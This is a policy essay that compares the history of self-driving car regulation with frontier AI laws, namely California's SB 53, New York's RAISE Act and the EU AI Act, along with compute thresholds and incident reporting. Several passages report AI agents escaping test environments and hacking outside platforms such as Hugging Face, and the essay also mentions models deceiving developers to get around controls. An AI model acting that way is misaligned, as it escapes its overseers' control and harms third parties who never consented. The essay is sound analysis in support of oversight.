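Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating their own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the expected pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At that rate, something the scenario expected in a year would take 16 months.

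Forecasts for 2025 alone were also better than Todd's summary suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The one bad miss was on Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which policymakers would have wanted forecast accurately.

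The car and AI forecasts are not quite comparable, because car forecasters predicted a service on public streets and AI forecasters mostly predicted test scores. Test scores are more like demonstrations, and car companies did well on those too. Todd also notes that AI has not had large effects on employment or the size of the economy so far, as most forecasters expected. But revenue, a rough measure of use, grew faster than the superforecasters predicted. People can use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong by checking its answers, while a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot correct a bad turn. The need for near-perfect reliability, which delayed the cars for years, therefore holds AI back mainly in work where a mistake does serious damage.

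Fast progress also leaves less time to write rules. Todd expected AI to manage six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which would mean task length doubled in about eight months. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, an ordinary California bill takes effect the January after it passes, and anything quicker needs a two-thirds vote, an executive order or some other special route. If a bill takes a year from introduction to enforcement, doubling every eight months would make the tasks AI can do almost three times as long in the meantime.

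### From voluntary frameworks to law

AI safety policy also began with voluntary documents. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework describing which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. Two years later California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, whereas car companies' safety self-assessments are still optional after a decade.

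Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The European Union's AI Act covers far more, but includes rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

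| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^25 operations in training, or chosen by the European Commission |
| When to report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Start of these duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

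SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about these risks, whereas nobody could sue a car company for publishing marketing material as its self-assessment.

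But companies still choose what to promise. Moses points out that no law sets a standard a model must meet before release. A developer can avoid breaking its framework by keeping it vague, just as a car company could fill its self-assessment with generalities. The maximum penalty is small, at $1 million per violation. Todd puts Anthropic's yearly revenue rate at around $65 billion in September 2026, so the company would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. European fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, which would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate.

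GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the California design by appealing to an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in bad rules, and acting too late may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check it. The same reasoning justified open-ended safety reports for cars in 2016, and it was sound then too. But California could easily repeat NHTSA's mistake of never reading the reports critically.

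The legislature dropped the provision that would have done most to prevent this, a requirement for independent audits from 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the sponsors removed it from an earlier version of SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. They also raised the revenue threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

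Companies have since invited outside reviewers on their own terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. Tesla likewise redacts its accounts of crashes, though it must give NHTSA the full text. METR's review is much better than an unread self-assessment, because experts saw the evidence and could say what was missing. But it is voluntary, and it gives the government no more access than the public has.

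### An incident the law did not reach

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A company has to report losing control of a model, or having one stolen, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. NHTSA's crash order is much broader. It covers minor crashes, which researchers used to judge the cars long before there were enough deaths to draw conclusions from.

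Minor incidents matter even more for AI than for self-driving cars. Suppose an official would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an AI system causes a catastrophe. By RAND's formula for test miles, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to prove from the record alone that the risk is lower. The only practical evidence comes from lesser events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a model escaping its test environment. A law that applies only after someone is injured will miss most of these events.

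In November 2026, a California state report recommended wider incident reporting. It followed dozens of incidents in which AI models left their test environments and attacked outside platforms, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### Counting operations

All three laws in the table use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Training a model takes many arithmetic operations, and for years, models trained with more operations were usually more capable. Developers can also estimate the number before training begins. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

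On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with considerably fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier of AI abilities. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms rather than more computing power. California's 10^26 threshold therefore missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

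The shortfall does not come from a loophole for later training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and teaches it to solve problems and write code. This second stage can use a lot of computing power. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. Anthropic's figure apparently includes later training too, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

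The EU AI Act counts somewhat more computation than California does. Its total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could use a large model to write training material for a small one and leave that computation out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model can also take on the duties of a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

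Even a careful count will miss more models over time. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same forum thread, estimated that new methods in 2026 let developers get the same result with about a third of the computing power. If so, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26, right at California's line. A second gain of that size would bring it to about 3 × 10^25, and a fourth would put it below the European line as well. Nesov also thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably still exceed 10^26. In that case, Anthropic remains a regulated developer and has to publish a framework, but it would not have to report incidents involving models below the line.

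This resembles how American car law treats steering wheels. Whether a car has one is easy to check and determines whether the company needs an exemption, but it has little to do with how well the software drives.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had favored lowering the threshold to 10^25 since June, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He gave no figures for the others, which keep theirs secret. A lower threshold would not subject many small companies to the heaviest duties, since the revenue test would still exempt them.

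Developers have also discussed limits based on ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A set level of loss would work as a trigger, and each company would promise not to pass it until the company could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, so it could make a model much better at hacking without changing the measure. The promise would also be voluntary.

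SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the definitions change only if the legislature passes a new law. Europe's law is easier to adjust, because the Commission can change the threshold on its own and can also add a particular model that falls below it.

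### Delays in Europe and a dispute in Washington

Europe has had more trouble with the rest of the AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The duties would start some months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay but replaced the flexible start with those two fixed dates.

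They were probably right, because the Commission's version would have made the start depend on work that officials were late in finishing. NHTSA's 2020 promise to reconsider compulsory self-assessments had a similar flaw. A useful trigger depends on what the technology does, not on whether the government has finished preparing.

In the United States the main dispute is over preemption, as it was for cars in 2017. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. Moses reports that in November 2026 the task force was still targeting California's laws, among others, and that any binding safety requirement would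 face federal opposition. SB 53 was still in force that month, and Congress had not passed a national law to replace it.

State AI laws have converged somewhat. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared American bills with the EU AI Act up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that copied what companies already did became law. CSIS suggests that these laws could serve as a model for Congress. It adds that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have stalled legislation before.

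### What a car has and a model lacks

A robotaxi company decides where its cars drive, so California's regulators can let it into one city, watch for a year and then let it into another. A general-purpose model can write a school essay, run a company's accounts and look for holes in a hospital's computer system, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still limit its use by releasing it to a few customers first or blocking certain requests. But once a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, nobody can take back the copies, while Waymo can update every car in its fleet.

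An AI company with enough computers can also offer a new model to the whole world in one day. Waymo took almost six years after opening to the public to reach 14 cities, because it had to buy cars and prepare each place. With AI, a slow expansion that would reveal problems happens only if the company chooses it or the law requires it.

Safety researchers could compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Some uses of AI allow a similar comparison, such as checking how often a model and a doctor miss tumors in the same scans. But nobody knows the human rate for the risks that SB 53 covers, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Even if that rate were low, a model that matched it could still be dangerous, because it can help thousands of people at once.

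The mileage problem carries over too, and it is worse for AI. Waymo's crash counts would have meant little without its mileage, and AI use has no natural unit like the mile. A regulator could count conversations or hours of work by AI agents, but an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet carries far less risk than an hour spent testing a bank's security.

The best measures so far could reveal a change in the speed or supervision of AI development, but they don't measure the rate of harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading, and by that estimate the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to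 26 percent in August.

That rising share also suggests that AI is helping to develop its successors, something the car industry never faced. McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, its abilities may improve faster even if developers do not train much larger models. Faster research would make old thresholds less useful and give officials less time to replace them.

A car regulator can also stop or restrict a service, as California did with Cruise's taxis and Waymo's freeway driving. None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a permit, so no state can withdraw one. The EU comes closest to having a car regulator's power, since the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

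The experience with cars is more useful for the problems that a model causes before anyone buys it. Just as a rule tied to public "deployment" could have missed a company that ran its own taxis, a rule tied to release misses AI developers' internal use of their strongest models. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped during testing. SB 53 partly anticipated this problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

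### Four conclusions from the same history

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer use the failed car bills of 2017 as a warning about AI. They count more than 1,500 pending state proposals, on subjects from chatbots to robot taxes, and fear that contradictory state rules would help China overtake the United States. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, test and launch leading models, but still allow state measures such as AI literacy programs. They point to China, which treats self-driving cars as a strategic industry and has national policies that leave room for local experiments.

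Their argument is stronger for AI than for cars. A taxi can follow Arizona's rules in Phoenix and California's in San Francisco, but a developer trains one model for all fifty states, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for everyone. Voters elsewhere could fairly object to that, and contradictory state rules would be a real problem. But the laws on frontier models mostly require similar documents, and most of the 1,500 proposals concern other things. The essay also repeats the weakness of the 2017 bills. If Congress barred states from regulating leading models before it had written a national standard, no government in the country would be checking them.

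Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA on safety, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. Her IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, presents five lessons. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that it lacks judgment when information is incomplete. She adds that models need constant maintenance as the world changes, and that they affect the systems around them, as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. She opposes a ban or a pause, and wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems, issue permits based on them and hire people who understand the technology.

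Parts of this have aged badly. She mocked people who claimed that machines could outsmart humans, and three years later AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. She also wrote that self-driving cars were rear-ended about twice as often as human drivers, but the IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Her practical advice does not depend on either claim. The technology has become much more capable, but cars still block emergency crews and software updates still introduce new faults. Operating boundaries are the hardest part to transfer, because a general-purpose model isn't confined to a mapped area, but regulators could set them for particular uses, such as prescribing drugs or controlling a power station.

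The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and argue that a new ability changes society only after people have built products around it and reorganized their work, which can take decades. They expect organizations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars. They recommend policies that make society more resilient, such as better defenses against hacking, over attempts to control who can build powerful models.

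The cars fit this account very well, and so does the small effect of AI on the wider economy so far. Resilience also passes the test of early and late arrival, because secure computers help a hospital in either case. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did not need any business to reorganize its work around them. One developer was testing them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, just as Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests.

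Others want binding rules before the worst harm is visible. Newsom vetoed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. As Moses describes it, the bill would have required the largest developers to test their models, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down promptly. Two years later, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, from November 2026, overlap with much of the bill. The state would set minimum standards, independent testers would check models throughout their development, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

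The history of self-driving cars supports some parts of this package more than others. An emergency power to stop a dangerous system doesn't require an agreed measure of safety, and it would have been worth having for cars in 2016. But shutting down a model could be a far bigger step than taking taxis off freeways, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it. Officials would therefore need a way to restrict some uses and leave others running. Outside testing works without a complete theory of what is safe, as the University of Michigan's tests of driving software showed. Minimum standards are harder to set. NHTSA still has none for driving after ten years, even though driving is a single task that people have measured for a century.

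The recommendations would also let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. Of all the proposals, this one has the least experience behind it, and the history of self-driving cars doesn't help in judging it. Its supporters can fairly reply that if the state waits for experience, a runaway process might leave no time to write the rule. But officials would have to decide how much human involvement keeps a project under the cap, and then measure it. The best published figure for one company is Anthropic's own estimate of 26 percent, which is based on its models' ratings of their own work.
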